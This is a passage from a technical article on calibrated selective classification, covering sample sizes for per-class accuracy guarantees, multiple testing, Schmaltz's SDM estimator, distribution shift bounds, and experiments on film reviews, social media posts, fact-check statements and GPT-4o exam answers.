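| 50 calibration cases | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 calibration cases | 0.032 | 0.010 |

An experiment on a public collection of emails shows this spread. Vovk ran the label-conditional method eight times at the 0.95 target, with a new random split each time. The miss rate for spam averaged 5.15 percent and ranged from 2.9 to 7.9 percent. That range is consistent with chance, because the expected standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points with roughly 400 spam messages in each calibration and test set.

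### The smallest group sets the sample size

Index-conditional calibration requires this evidence for every true label and every predicted label. The classifier from the second section that just met the standard, after cutting its mistakes on class 0 from ten to five, had 1,000 accepted cases. Here are its four accuracies with their lower limits:

| Group | Right | Accuracy | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
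| Really class 0 | 895 of 900 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Really class 1 | 96 of 100 | 0.960 | 0.911 |
| Labelled class 0 | 895 of 899 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Labelled class 1 | 96 of 101 | 0.950 | 0.899 |

All four measured accuracies meet the 0.95 target, but only the two large groups have enough cases to show that their true accuracy meets it too. The true accuracy of the label "class 1" could plausibly be 0.90.

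A developer therefore has to plan for the smallest group. If one class makes up a tenth of the accepted set, getting 59 cases of it takes about 590 accepted cases. At an acceptance rate of 30 percent, that requires labelling nearly 2,000 test cases. If the class makes up a hundredth of the accepted set, it requires labelling nearly 20,000. A stricter rule may be more accurate but harder to verify, because it accepts fewer cases.

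### Many groups and many thresholds

Whether testing 2C groups requires a stricter confidence level depends on the claim. Suppose all 2C lower limits must reach 0.95 before a developer announces that a classifier meets the standard. If the classifier does not meet it, at least one group has a true accuracy below 0.95, and that group passes its test at most 5 percent of the time. The chance of a false announcement is therefore at most 5 percent, even without a stricter confidence level. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* uses the same reasoning to test two requirements at once.

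Good classifiers can fail, because they have to pass every test. With two labels and 59 accepted cases of each class, a classifier must answer all 118 cases correctly to pass. One with a true accuracy of 0.99 on both classes passes only 31 percent of the time.

A correction is necessary if the developer tests many classifiers and reports the ones that pass. Suppose ten classifiers all have a true accuracy just below 0.95, and the developer tests each on 59 fresh cases. The chance that at least one gets a perfect result is about 39 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent among the ten tests, so each classifier needs 104 error-free cases instead of 59. The same correction applies if the developer publishes a lower limit for each group and wants all the limits to hold at once. Four groups need 86 error-free cases each, and the 20 groups of a ten-class problem need 117 each.

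The developer can test thresholds with a less demanding method called fixed-sequence testing. Before looking at the labels, they list the thresholds from strictest to loosest. They then test each in turn at the full 5 percent level and stop at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

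For the 1,000 invented statements from the first section, the threshold of 0.99 accepts 200 statements with two errors, and the lower limit on overall accuracy is 0.969. At the next threshold, 0.90, the lower limit is 0.942, below the 0.95 target, so the procedure stops and keeps 0.99. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search, which splits its allowance over ten steps, gives a lower limit of 0.954 for the 200 statements accepted at 0.99. Starting with the strictest threshold has a drawback for index-conditional calibration, because that threshold accepts the fewest cases. If it leaves fewer than 59 in any group, the procedure stops before accepting anything.

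### Schmaltz's effective sample size

These calculations give every accepted case in a group the same support. In an appendix to *Activations*, Schmaltz gives each new case its own effective sample size, so that cases with a looser connection to the training data get wider error margins:

1. Calculate the region score q′ of the new case.
2. For each class, count the calibration cases whose q′ is no higher. These counts are the effective sample sizes.
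3. Use the smallest count, n̂, to calculate a margin ε.
4. Subtract ε from the Distance d, recalculate the SDM score and q′, and apply the acceptance rule to the lower values.

The formula for the margin is the same as in the first version of the estimator. It comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, where the gap is between the observed distribution and the true one:

P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

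Schmaltz sets the right side to 1 − α, so the accuracy target is also the confidence level. Raising the target from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore widens the margin by a fifth.

Suppose a statement has q = 98, d = 0.6 and raw scores of 2 and 0, and the rule uses a boundary of 95 and a class threshold of 0.96. Without a margin, the statement's SDM score is 0.996 and the rule accepts it. With n̂ = 400, ε is 0.07, the score falls to 0.993 and q′ to 96.6, and the rule still accepts it. With n̂ = 50, ε is 0.19 and the rule rejects the statement because q′ falls to about 90, below the boundary.

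The DKW inequality bounds the whole distribution at once, so it is very cautious when only one threshold matters. Zwart simulated a 0.90 target with 100 calibration cases, allowing a 10 percent chance that coverage in the next 100 cases would fall below the target. Coverage fell below the target 41 percent of the time with the ordinary threshold, 9.6 percent with the Beta correction, and 0.04 percent with a DKW correction.

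As in the first version, Schmaltz has to assume that the effective sample size increases with the region score. Neither the DKW inequality nor the data establishes this. For the margin on d, the assumption is a reasonable precaution because it gives weakly supported cases a wider margin than the raw number of calibration distances would.

Schmaltz also proposes using the same counts in the Beta distribution for the class-conditional half of the standard, where this is harder to defend. The class thresholds come from calibration cases at or above the boundary, but the count for a newly accepted case consists largely of cases below it. In the experiment with Phi-3.5 and the true and false statements, the rule accepted about 360 of roughly 1,500 true calibration statements. An accepted case would get an effective sample size of about 1,100 or more for that class, and a standard deviation of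 at most 0.007. Using only the 360 or so cases that determine the threshold gives a standard deviation of 0.011. Raising the boundary makes the mismatch worse, because the count increases while fewer cases determine the threshold.

Schmaltz omits the Beta term from the main results, treating it as negligible given the size of the calibration splits and the rounding of the reported accuracies. This is reasonable for the film reviews, where each class has about 3,000 or more accepted calibration cases and the standard deviation is about 0.004. It is less clearly reasonable for the true statements, where the standard deviation exceeds 0.01. Sampling variation in the test set matters more, since one published test result is based on only about 30 accepted statements.

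Schmaltz tests only the rule without the margin, partly on the grounds that if this rule is well calibrated, the stricter rule with the margin will be too. This is plausible but doesn't follow, because the stricter rule accepts a subset of the same cases, and that subset can be less accurate than the whole if the margin mostly removes correct answers. A developer who deploys the stricter rule would need to count its errors separately, probably on fewer accepted cases.

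## Why can the 0.95 guarantee fail when the data change?

Labelling more cases reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if new cases come from a different distribution. A million calibration cases would then give a very precise estimate of accuracy on the original distribution, not the new one. In *Universal Verification*, Schmaltz calls the method's estimates "remarkably robust" to distribution shifts, but the support comes from experiments, because the derivation assumes no shift.

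Once the developer has fixed the rule, the input alone determines whether the classifier answers and which label it gives. Accuracy on the accepted set can then change for only two reasons: different inputs arrive, or the correct labels for the same inputs change. The two halves of index-conditional calibration respond differently:

| Shift | What stays the same | Class-conditional accuracy | Prediction-conditional accuracy |
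|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The inputs that go with each true label | Unchanged | Can fall |
| Covariate shift | The probability of each label for a given input | Can fall | Can fall, unless every accepted answer has at least a 0.95 chance of being right |
| Concept shift | The inputs | Can fall | Can fall |

### Label shift

Label shift can make true statements rarer, but it doesn't change the mix of statements within that class. Suppose the classifier accepts 240 of every 1,000 true statements and labels 233 of those correctly. These rates stay the same when true statements are ten times as rare, so its class-conditional accuracy is still 0.97.

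Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) make the same point about label-conditional conformal sets in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*. A new case is still exchangeable with the calibration cases that share its label, so the guarantee holds for every label and any mixture of labels, even when the change in proportions is unknown. However, the sets tend to be larger when the classes overlap. Ordinary conformal sets, which use a single threshold for all labels, lack this protection. In one simulation, they missed their coverage target when the shares of three classes changed from 10, 60 and 30 percent to 30, 20 and 50 percent, even though they used the best possible classifier for the original data.

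Prediction-conditional accuracy does depend on the class proportions. Suppose both class-conditional accuracies are 0.97. If the accepted set contains 1,000 cases of each class, predictions of class 1 are also right 97 percent of the time. Now suppose class 1 makes up only 5 percent of the accepted set, or 100 cases out of 2,000. The classifier labels 97 of them correctly, but it also labels 57 of the 1,900 class 0 cases as class 1. Only 97 of its 154 predictions of class 1, or 63 percent, are right.

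The break-even point is easiest to find with odds. The odds that a prediction of class 1 is right are

(accepted class 1 cases / accepted class 0 cases) × 0.97 / 0.03

The last fraction is about 32. An accuracy of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so there must be at least 19/32, or about 0.59, accepted class 1 cases for each accepted class 0 case. The accuracy of class 1 predictions therefore falls below 0.95 when class 1 makes up less than about 37 percent of the accepted set.

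Overall accuracy is 0.97 in both examples, so it doesn't show the problem. The accuracy of the label "class 0" rises from 0.97 to 0.998.

Scores that were accurate before the shift also become wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the correction, which follows from Bayes' rule: multiply each label's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the results sum to 1. In one of their examples, two classes start out equally common, and then class 1 grows to 80 percent of cases. The ratios are 1.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 0. An input with a score of 0.5 now has an 80 percent chance of belonging to class 1. For a developer with a 0.95 target, the more worrying change is at the other end, where a prediction of class 0 with a score of 0.95 is now right only 83 percent of the time:

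(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1.6) = 0.83

In the limitations section of *Activations*, Schmaltz argues that accepted cases are relatively robust to label shift because the estimator sets a threshold for each class. This is correct for class-conditional accuracy. But the thresholds take no account of how common the classes will be in new data, so they don't protect prediction-conditional accuracy. What protects it is accuracy to spare:

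| Class-conditional accuracy, both classes | Smallest share of the accepted set at which the label "class 1" reaches 0.95 | Accuracy of that label when class 1 is 5% of the accepted set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | 37% | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 0.995 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 0.98 |

The top row is the equal-classes condition from the third section. Schmaltz's estimators often do better. On the film reviews in the calibration split, the estimator built on Phi-3.5 had class-conditional accuracies of 0.99 and accepted about 76 percent of negative reviews and 64 percent of positive ones. At those rates, its "positive" predictions would meet the target as long as positive reviews made up at least roughly 19 percent of all reviews. It is fair to call this "relatively robust", but the thresholds alone guarantee only the result in the top row.

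The guarantee can fail as soon as a developer deploys the rule. Schmaltz assumes that the training and calibration data contain about equal numbers of each class. If only 5 percent of the cases that users submit belong to class 1, the label shift is large.

Schmaltz's experiments provide little evidence about the effect of label shift. The test sets of film reviews and statements are almost evenly split between the two labels, and Schmaltz balanced the set of social media posts. Another test set contains statements with their words in random order, all labeled false. If the classifier accepts even one of them as "true", its accuracy among accepted "true" predictions is zero. But scrambling the words also changes the inputs drastically, so this set can't isolate the effect of label shift.

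Pure label shift may also be less common than its simple definition suggests. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider it a reasonable assumption in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms, for example when a classifier trained in ordinary times is used in a pandemic. The assumption is less plausible for false statements. If they become more common because a new rumour is spreading, the typical false statement has also changed, so class-conditional accuracy can fall too.

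### Covariate shift

A group's accuracy is an average over its inputs, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if no single input becomes harder. The classifier in the second section was right on 99.9 percent of geography statements and 91 percent of contract law statements, and it met the target with equal numbers of each. If contract law grows to more than about 55 percent of the accepted set, accuracy drops below 95 percent. If it grows to 80 percent, accuracy is 92.8 percent. If accuracy within each topic is about the same for both labels, both halves of the standard fail together.

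Accurate scores would solve half of this problem. Suppose every accepted answer really had at least a 0.95 chance of being right. Any average of those chances would also be at least 0.95, so prediction-conditional accuracy would hold for any mix of inputs. Class-conditional accuracy could still fail. Take 1,000 accepted statements, each with a 0.96 chance that its label is right:

| Labelled "true" | Labelled "false" | False statements labelled correctly | False statements labelled "true" | Class-conditional accuracy for false statements |
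|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 480 | 20 | 0.96 |
| 900 | 100 | 96 | 36 | 0.73 |

Both predicted labels are right 96 percent of the time in each row. But the second row has far more statements that look true, and the few of them that are false offset much of the benefit of the classifier's correct predictions on the rest.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, point out that a model that had learned the true probabilities would stay calibrated on new inputs, but real scores are rarely that accurate. In one experiment, they drew training and test points from two overlapping distributions of different shapes, with the same relation between position and label in both. They trained a small neural network on a limited sample from the training distribution and recalibrated it with labelled data from that distribution. Among points that scored between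 0.7 and 0.8, 70 to 80 percent of those from the training distribution were positive, as they should be, but nearly all of those from the test distribution were positive. Recalibrating on the original data could even make the scores less accurate on the test data than leaving them alone.

A similar problem occurred with images. A network was trained on one collection of handwritten digits with a technique meant to adapt it to a second. It labelled 70 percent of the second collection correctly, but its confidence on that collection was still badly off, even after standard recalibration on the first. The technique was designed to improve accuracy, and better accuracy doesn't ensure accurate confidence.

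Rejecting unfamiliar inputs helps with one important type of covariate shift, in which those inputs become more common. Suppose a simple score threshold accepts familiar inputs, on which the classifier is right 99 percent of the time, and some unfamiliar ones, on which it is right 60 percent of the time. If unfamiliar inputs make up 5 percent of the accepted set, accuracy is 97 percent. If their share grows to 40 percent, accuracy falls to 83 percent. A rule that rejects all unfamiliar inputs keeps its accuracy of 99 percent, and only its acceptance rate falls.

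Schmaltz's main argument for the SDM estimator's robustness is that it rejects cases with a Similarity or Distance of zero, so these cases can become arbitrarily more common without changing the accuracy of the accepted set, all else being equal. The argument is sound and applies to both halves of the standard. Methods that use only a score threshold lack this protection because their measured accuracy averages over familiar and unfamiliar cases in the calibration split's proportions.

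Accuracy can also change when the mix of familiar inputs changes. If the training data contain plenty of geography and contract law, statements on both topics can pass the rule, and a shift from one topic to the other changes accuracy even though every input is still familiar.

Distance also lowers a case's score gradually, and only a Distance of zero guarantees rejection. The rule in the fourth section rejected a statement with a Similarity of 98, a Distance of 0.1 and raw scores of 2 and 0. If the raw scores were 10 and 0, the SDM score would be 0.990 and the region score would be 95.5, just above the boundary of 95.0. The classifier would then accept the statement if the class threshold were no higher than 0.99.

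Finally, the estimator can fail to detect that an input differs from the training data. The adaptor learns positions that separate the labels in the training data, so a detail that didn't matter there may have little effect on an input's position. Suppose the training data contain only statements in the present tense, including many false ones like "Bonn is the capital of Germany". The new statement "Bonn was the capital of West Germany" is true, but if tense has little effect on its position, it may land among the false ones. It would then have a high Similarity and a high Distance, and the classifier would accept it with the wrong label.

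### Concept shift

Under concept shift, the correct labels change, but the inputs can keep the same distribution. The predicted label, the raw scores, Similarity, Distance and the region score depend only on the input and on data the estimator stored earlier, so they don't change if the inputs don't. The acceptance rate and the distribution of scores also stay the same, so unlabelled data may not reveal the problem, however much of it there is.

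For example, a classifier that accepted "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" as true in 2019 would give it the same label and score in 2021. A long run of matching neighbours does not prevent this error, because their labels are also from 2019. Some of those neighbours, such as "British voters elect members of the European Parliament", may have become false for the same reason, so one event can produce a cluster of confident errors.

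If the correct label flips for 3 percent of accepted statements, regardless of whether the classifier was right about them, an accuracy of 0.97 falls to about 0.94. Accuracy on a single label can fall much further. Suppose the classifier accepts 1,000 statements and labels 100 of them "true", of which 97 are true. If 30 of those 97 become false, overall accuracy drops by 3 percentage points, but the share of "true" predictions that are right drops from 97 to 67 percent.

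Events that change the facts often also change what people write about, so there may be indirect signs of the shift, but these are not guaranteed. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider it hopeless to reason about uncertainty on new data without some information about the type of shift. Schmaltz concedes that "it is not possible to maintain calibration over all possible distribution shifts", and adds in a footnote that modelling a concept shift requires information from outside the SDM estimator.

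### Why a low acceptance rate makes the guarantee fragile

Even a small change in the data can have a large effect on a classifier that answers rarely. Suppose it answers a share c of all cases and is right on a share a of those. Right answers then make up ca of all cases, and wrong answers make up c(1 − a).

Now let the distribution change so that the probability of any event rises or falls by at most ε. (The smallest ε for which this is true is called the total variation distance between the old and new distributions.) In the worst case, accepted right answers lose ε and accepted wrong answers gain ε. The acceptance rate is still c, and the new accuracy is

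(ca − ε) / c = a − ε/c

No other change of this size does more damage, because right answers can't lose more than ε and wrong answers can't gain more. (This assumes that ε is no larger than ca. Beyond that, accuracy can fall to zero.)

With a = 0.97, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, accuracy can fall to 0.87. A classifier that answers every case can fall only to 0.96. In 10,000 cases, the selective classifier accepts 1,000 and is right on 970. Here is what can happen if 100 of the 10,000 change:

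| Change in 100 cases | Accepted | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected cases give way to other rejected cases | 1,000 | 970 | 0.97 |
| Accepted, correctly labelled cases give way to rejected ones | 900 | 870 | 0.967 |
| Rejected cases give way to accepted, mislabelled ones | 1,100 | 970 | 0.882 |
| Accepted, correctly labelled cases give way to accepted, mislabelled ones | 1,000 | 870 | 0.870 |

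If the new cases are unfamiliar and the estimator rejects them, the worst outcome is 0.967. But a concept shift that affects 1 percent of cases can cause a drop to 0.870 without changing any inputs.

A stricter threshold usually raises accuracy, but it also lowers the acceptance rate, so a given shift can reduce accuracy more. In the first section's invented example, a threshold of 0.90 accepts 50 percent of statements with 96 percent accuracy, and a threshold of 0.99 accepts 20 percent with 99 percent accuracy. After a 1 percent shift, the lowest possible accuracy is 94 percent for both. After a 2 percent shift, it is 92 percent for the 0.90 threshold and 89 percent for the 0.99 threshold.

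In Schmaltz's results on the calibration splits, the estimator built on Phi-3.5 accepted 69 percent of film reviews with an accuracy of 0.99, so it would take a shift of at least 2.8 percent to bring overall accuracy below 0.95. The estimator accepted only 31 percent of the true and false statements, with an accuracy that rounds to 1.00. A shift of about 1.5 percent could be enough there, even though the initial accuracy was higher.

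For index-conditional calibration, c is the even smaller share of all cases that belong to the group. Accepted true statements made up about 12 percent of that calibration split, and the classifier labelled 99 percent of them correctly. A 1 percent shift could reduce that accuracy to 91 percent. If a group makes up less than 1 percent of all cases, the same shift could leave none of its cases correctly labelled.

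These are worst cases, and most shifts of the same size do much less harm. If a random 1 percent of cases changed, only about 1 percent of the accepted cases would change. The bound matters most when something concentrates the changes among accepted cases. For example, someone who wants false statements to get through could try different wordings until the classifier accepts one as true, then use it repeatedly.

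### The coverage-gap bound

There is a similar bound for conformal sets. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, put the n calibration cases and the new case in a sequence Z. They write Zⁱ for the same sequence after swapping the new case with calibration case i. For ordinary split conformal prediction at a target of α, they prove that

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ α − (1 / (n + 1)) × Σ d(Z, Zⁱ), summed over i from 1 to n

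where d is the total variation distance. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes this distance as a measure of how far the data are from exchangeable. If they are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case. So if all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case from another at a distance of ε, coverage is at least 0.95 − 2ε. A more direct argument gives 0.95 − ε here, because for any given calibration split, the set covering the new case is a single event, and its probability changes by at most ε. But the general bound also applies when the data drift over time or when cases depend on one another.

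A 1 percent shift can therefore reduce coverage by at most 2 percentage points, but it can reduce accuracy on an accepted set by 10 points when c is 0.1. The effects differ because coverage is an average over all cases. If a developer applies the conformal method only to accepted cases, the relevant distance is between the old and new accepted sets, and it can be as large as ε/c.

A large change in the raw data isn't always a problem. Barber and colleagues prove a stronger version of the bound that compares only the scores the method uses. If a publisher switches from American to British spelling, old and new texts may be easy to tell apart, so the distance between the two sets of texts is close to 1. But if the classifier's scores hardly depend on spelling, coverage will barely change. The ε/c bound likewise depends only on how often the classifier is right, wrong or silent, though measuring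 that requires labels.

The bound also doesn't determine whether coverage will fall or rise. In an example from Barber and colleagues, coverage is too low when an outcome becomes noisier over time and too high when it becomes less noisy. Similarly, the classifier in Pampari and Ermon's simulation was right on the test points more often than its scores of 0.7 to 0.8 implied. A developer therefore can't conclude from a change in the data that accuracy is below the target.

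Barber and colleagues tested the effect on electricity data from two Australian states. They predicted how much power passed between the states, using ranges that should contain the true amount 90 percent of the time. Their method was full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer instead of setting aside a calibration split. With the data in their original order, the ranges contained the true amount only 85.2 percent of the time, because the amounts were more erratic in the middle of the period. When they shuffled the same data, the ranges contained it 89.9 percent of the time. Shuffling makes the data exchangeable, so this is good evidence that the change over time caused the shortfall.

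Coverage fell further below its target in a test on the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. The target was again 90 percent, but actual coverage was 74.3 percent. Both tasks involve predicting numbers, but the conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability in the same way when predicting labels.

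If new cases have nothing in common with the earlier data, the bound is too loose to be useful. Barber and colleagues note that no method could guarantee coverage in that situation without further assumptions. They leave open whether a developer can tell from a particular dataset if coverage is likely to hold.

They also prove a tighter bound for when 90 percent of the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the new cases and the other 10 percent could be anything. If all the cases are independent, the miss rate at a 0.95 target is then at most 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6 percent. The miss rate could be much higher if 10 percent of the new cases are of a kind that the calibration split lacks. The sets could miss every one of those cases, which could raise the overall miss rate to about 14.5 percent. A developer who doesn't know which topics users will ask about therefore risks less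 by including too many in the calibration split than by including too few.

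## What happened to 0.95 targets on shifted test data?

The bounds in the previous section describe the worst that a shift of a given size can do, so experiments are needed to show what ordinary shifts do. In *Universal Verification* and *Activations*, Schmaltz trained and calibrated classifiers on one kind of text, then applied the resulting acceptance rules to another. The newest language models in these tests date from 2024, so the accuracies are out of date. The comparisons between acceptance rules should be less dated, because the competing rules used the same language models.

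### From film reviews to social media posts

For the first paper, Schmaltz trained and calibrated classifiers on about 18,000 film reviews to label texts as positive or negative. Each classifier combined a frozen language model of 1.2 billion parameters with a small trained layer. One test set contained 1,583 more film reviews. The other contained 4,750 social media posts, half of them positive, which differ from the reviews in topic, style and length.

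On the film reviews, every rule met the standard. Accepting predictions with a softmax score of at least 0.95 kept 87 percent of reviews, and all four conditional accuracies were at least 0.98. The SDM estimator accepted predictions for 65 percent of reviews, and 99.6 percent of those were correct. This was an easy test, because the classifiers were right on 97 percent of the reviews without abstaining.

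The posts were much harder. In the table below, temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant fitted to the calibration split, and RAPS is a variant of the conformal method APS. The first five rows use a layer trained in the ordinary way:

| Rule at the 0.95 target | Posts accepted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on accepted posts that were really positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 100% | 0.693 | 0.394 |
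| Softmax score | 46% | 0.861 | 0.251 |
| Temperature scaling | 41% | 0.874 | 0.223 |
| APS | 62% | 0.795 | 0.346 |
| RAPS | 63% | 0.786 | 0.336 |
| SDM estimator | 0% | none | none |

With the softmax threshold, every error was a positive post labelled negative. The classifier accepted about 380 positive posts and labelled about 95 of them correctly.

Abstaining lowered accuracy on positive posts from 39 percent, when the classifier had to answer, to 25 percent on the ones it accepted. The classifier labelled 80 percent of all posts negative, and most of its high scores were for negative predictions, so about 20 percent of the mislabelled positive posts cleared the threshold, compared with about 10 percent of the correctly labelled ones. The other three rules also raised overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on positive posts.

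The SDM estimator rejected all 4,750 posts. Its own layer, trained with the SDM formula, classified 77 percent of them correctly when rejection was not allowed. It also erred in the opposite direction, labelling 70 percent of the posts positive. A developer could not have predicted the direction of the errors from knowing that the training data were film reviews.

The first version of the estimator subtracts a margin for small samples, but a variant without the margin also rejected every post, so the margin doesn't explain the result. A third variant adds the margin. It accepted 35 percent of posts, labelled them all positive and was right on 82 percent of them. Schmaltz includes this variant only for analysis. It is lenient because it adds the widest margin to the cases with the least support in the calibration data.

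An empty accepted set automatically meets the definition, so the result shows only that the estimator can abstain on unfamiliar text, not that its answers there would be accurate.

Rejecting everything also meant discarding the SDM layer's correct labels for about 3,650 posts. The softmax threshold would have saved a person from reading about 2,200 posts, but about 300 of those, or roughly one in seven, would have had wrong labels. Rejecting everything is the better of these two options if a wrong label is more than about seven times as bad as having to read a post.

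Wrong labels matter even if the aim is only to estimate public opinion, because the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out. Someone who counted the accepted labels would have concluded that more than 90 percent of the posts were negative, when half were positive.

### Fact-check statements

The next shift is harder for a person to see because the training and test sets both consist of simple factual sentences. For training and calibration, Schmaltz used 6,000 true and false statements that earlier researchers had generated from templates and a knowledge base. Those researchers produced the 245 test statements by having a language model continue from a true statement, and human annotators then labeled each result true or false. The classifier, which combined a 3.2-billion-parameter model with Mixtral, was right on only about 63 percent of the test statements when it classified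 all of them.

The published percentages for the softmax threshold are consistent with 99 accepted statements, of which the classifier labelled 82 correctly. Only 19 of the 99 were false, and the classifier labelled 15 of those "true", so its accuracy was 0.21 on the false statements and 0.83 overall.

The SDM estimator accepted 13 percent of the statements, or about 32. They were all true, and it labelled them all "true".

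As the fifth section explained, 32 right answers out of 32 cannot establish an accuracy of 0.95, but they do show that the selection worked much better than chance. When the same classifier had to answer every time, only 58.5 percent of its "true" labels were right. If 32 of those labels were picked at random, the chance that all of them would be right is less than one in ten million.

Accuracy can't be calculated for false statements or for predictions of "false", because the accepted set contained neither. Schmaltz counts this as a success for index-conditional calibration, which is consistent with the preference for rejection over error. A user would still have a classifier that could confirm some true statements but never flag a false one.

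The same thing happened in *Activations* with Phi-3.5, where the estimator accepted 12 percent of the test statements, all of them true and correctly labelled. On the calibration split, it had accepted 38 percent of the false statements. At that rate it would have accepted about 47 of the roughly 125 false statements in the test set, but it accepted none. One possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that false statements written by a language model resemble the template-based ones less closely than the true statements do.

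### GPT-4o on a harder exam

Schmaltz also tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose internal states are not available to outsiders. The model answered four-choice questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. For each question, it gave a letter, a confidence score and a short explanation.

The SDM layer received seven numbers per question. Three were average probabilities of the words in each part of the response. The other four represented the letters A to D, with the stated confidence for the chosen letter and zeros for the rest. The training and calibration data contained about 102,000 questions, nearly all from MMLU's material and only 29 from MMLU-Pro.

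| Rule at the 0.95 target | MMLU: accepted | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: accepted | MMLU-Pro: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no abstentions | 100% | 0.832 | 100% | 0.648 |
| Probability of the answer letter | 74% | 0.921 | 51% | 0.870 |
| Stated confidence | 35% | 0.953 | 16% | 0.857 |
| SDM estimator | 38% | 0.957 | 22% | 0.958 |

Stated confidence looked reliable on MMLU but missed the target by nine percentage points on MMLU-Pro. The SDM estimator's accuracy stayed the same on the harder questions, while its acceptance rate fell from 38 to 22 percent. A developer would want a selective classifier to behave this way, and this is probably the most useful result in the paper. The estimator still accepted a substantial number of answers on MMLU-Pro, about 1,200, which it did not do on the posts.

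With 1,200 answers and an observed accuracy of 0.958, the 95 percent lower confidence limit is about 0.947, so the true accuracy could still be slightly below the 0.95 target. For MMLU, with more than 5,300 accepted answers, the lower limit is about 0.952, which is above the target.

The table also gives only overall accuracy, so it doesn't test the full definition, which requires eight accuracies when there are four labels. The estimator made about 50 errors on MMLU-Pro. If it predicted each letter about 300 times and half of the errors fell on one letter, its predictions of that letter would be right only about 92 percent of the time. Nothing suggests that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the published figures.

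Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Schmaltz found five computer science questions in MMLU-Pro where an accepted answer disagreed with the key. Schmaltz judged the key wrong in the four with the highest scores and considered the fifth question arguably ambiguous. True accuracy may therefore be higher than 0.958. However, checking only disagreements can only raise the estimate, because it would miss any question where the model and the key were wrong in the same way.

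In another experiment in the paper, Phi-3.5 wrote out its answers and an SDM estimator checked them. The paper again gives only overall accuracy. On the fact-check statements, the estimator accepted 15 percent of the answers with an accuracy of 0.973, which is consistent with 36 correct out of 37. On the posts, it accepted less than 1 percent, all of them correct. After fine-tuning, Phi-3.5 labelled 90 percent of the posts correctly, but the estimator still accepted less than 1 percent. If it had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the developer could have accepted 94 percent of the posts at the 0.95 target.

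### When the overall figure passes and a label fails

The later paper reports all four conditional accuracies. Schmaltz repeated the tests on reviews, posts and statements with Phi-3.5 and Mixtral, and added a Bayesian baseline. This baseline uses a distribution of values for each weight in the network's last layer, instead of the usual single value, so its probabilities reflect some of the uncertainty left over from training. All the Bayesian classifiers met the target on film reviews.

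These are some of the results on the 4,750 posts:

| Language model and rule | Accepted | Overall accuracy | Lowest conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 alone, softmax | 96% | 0.78 | 0.54 (really positive) |
| Phi-3.5 with ordinary layer, softmax | 9% | 0.85 | 0.57 (really negative) |
| Phi-3.5, Bayesian | about 7% | 0.94 | 0.89 (really negative) |
| Phi-3.5, SDM | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
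| Mixtral alone, softmax | 99% | 0.68 | 0.35 (really positive) |
| Mixtral with ordinary layer, softmax | 10% | 0.87 | 0.66 (labelled negative) |
| Mixtral, Bayesian | about 12% | 0.96 | 0.79 (labelled negative) |
| Mixtral, SDM | about 2% | 0.95 | 0.9487 (really negative, and labelled negative) |

The Bayesian classifier built on Mixtral had an overall accuracy of 0.96 on the posts it accepted, which meets the 0.95 target, but its negative labels were right only 79 percent of the time. The posts were evenly split between positive and negative, but the classifier accepted about ten positive posts for every negative one, so its correct positive labels dominate the overall figure. It labelled roughly 80 accepted posts negative, and about 17 of those were positive. If negative labels had a true accuracy of 0.95, that many errors in 80 cases would almost never occur, so the small sample alone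 does not explain the failure.

Part of the problem comes from the trained layers. Without abstentions, the ordinary layer raised Phi-3.5's accuracy on film reviews from 0.91 to 0.96 but lowered it on posts from 0.76 to 0.59. A developer who tested only on film reviews would have missed the drop.

The SDM estimator built on Mixtral just missed the 0.95 target. Its accuracy was 0.9487 both on accepted negative posts and on accepted posts it labeled negative. Schmaltz reports these two figures to four decimal places, but at the precision used in most of the table they would have rounded to 0.95. Given the share of posts involved, 0.9487 fits only 37 correct out of 39. Together with the other published figures, this implies that the estimator accepted between 84 and 88 posts and made four errors, two on each kind of post.

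With 39 cases, one error meets the 0.95 target and two errors miss it. A classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 0.95 would make two or more errors 59 percent of the time. The 95 percent lower limit on the true accuracy is about 0.85, and the upper limit is about 0.99. The result therefore misses the target, but it is only weak evidence that the estimator is unreliable on posts, and equally weak evidence that it is reliable at the 0.95 level.

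As with the statements, the counts show that selection helped. When it could not abstain, the same classifier was right on 77 percent of posts. At that rate, it would have made about 20 errors in 86 posts instead of four.

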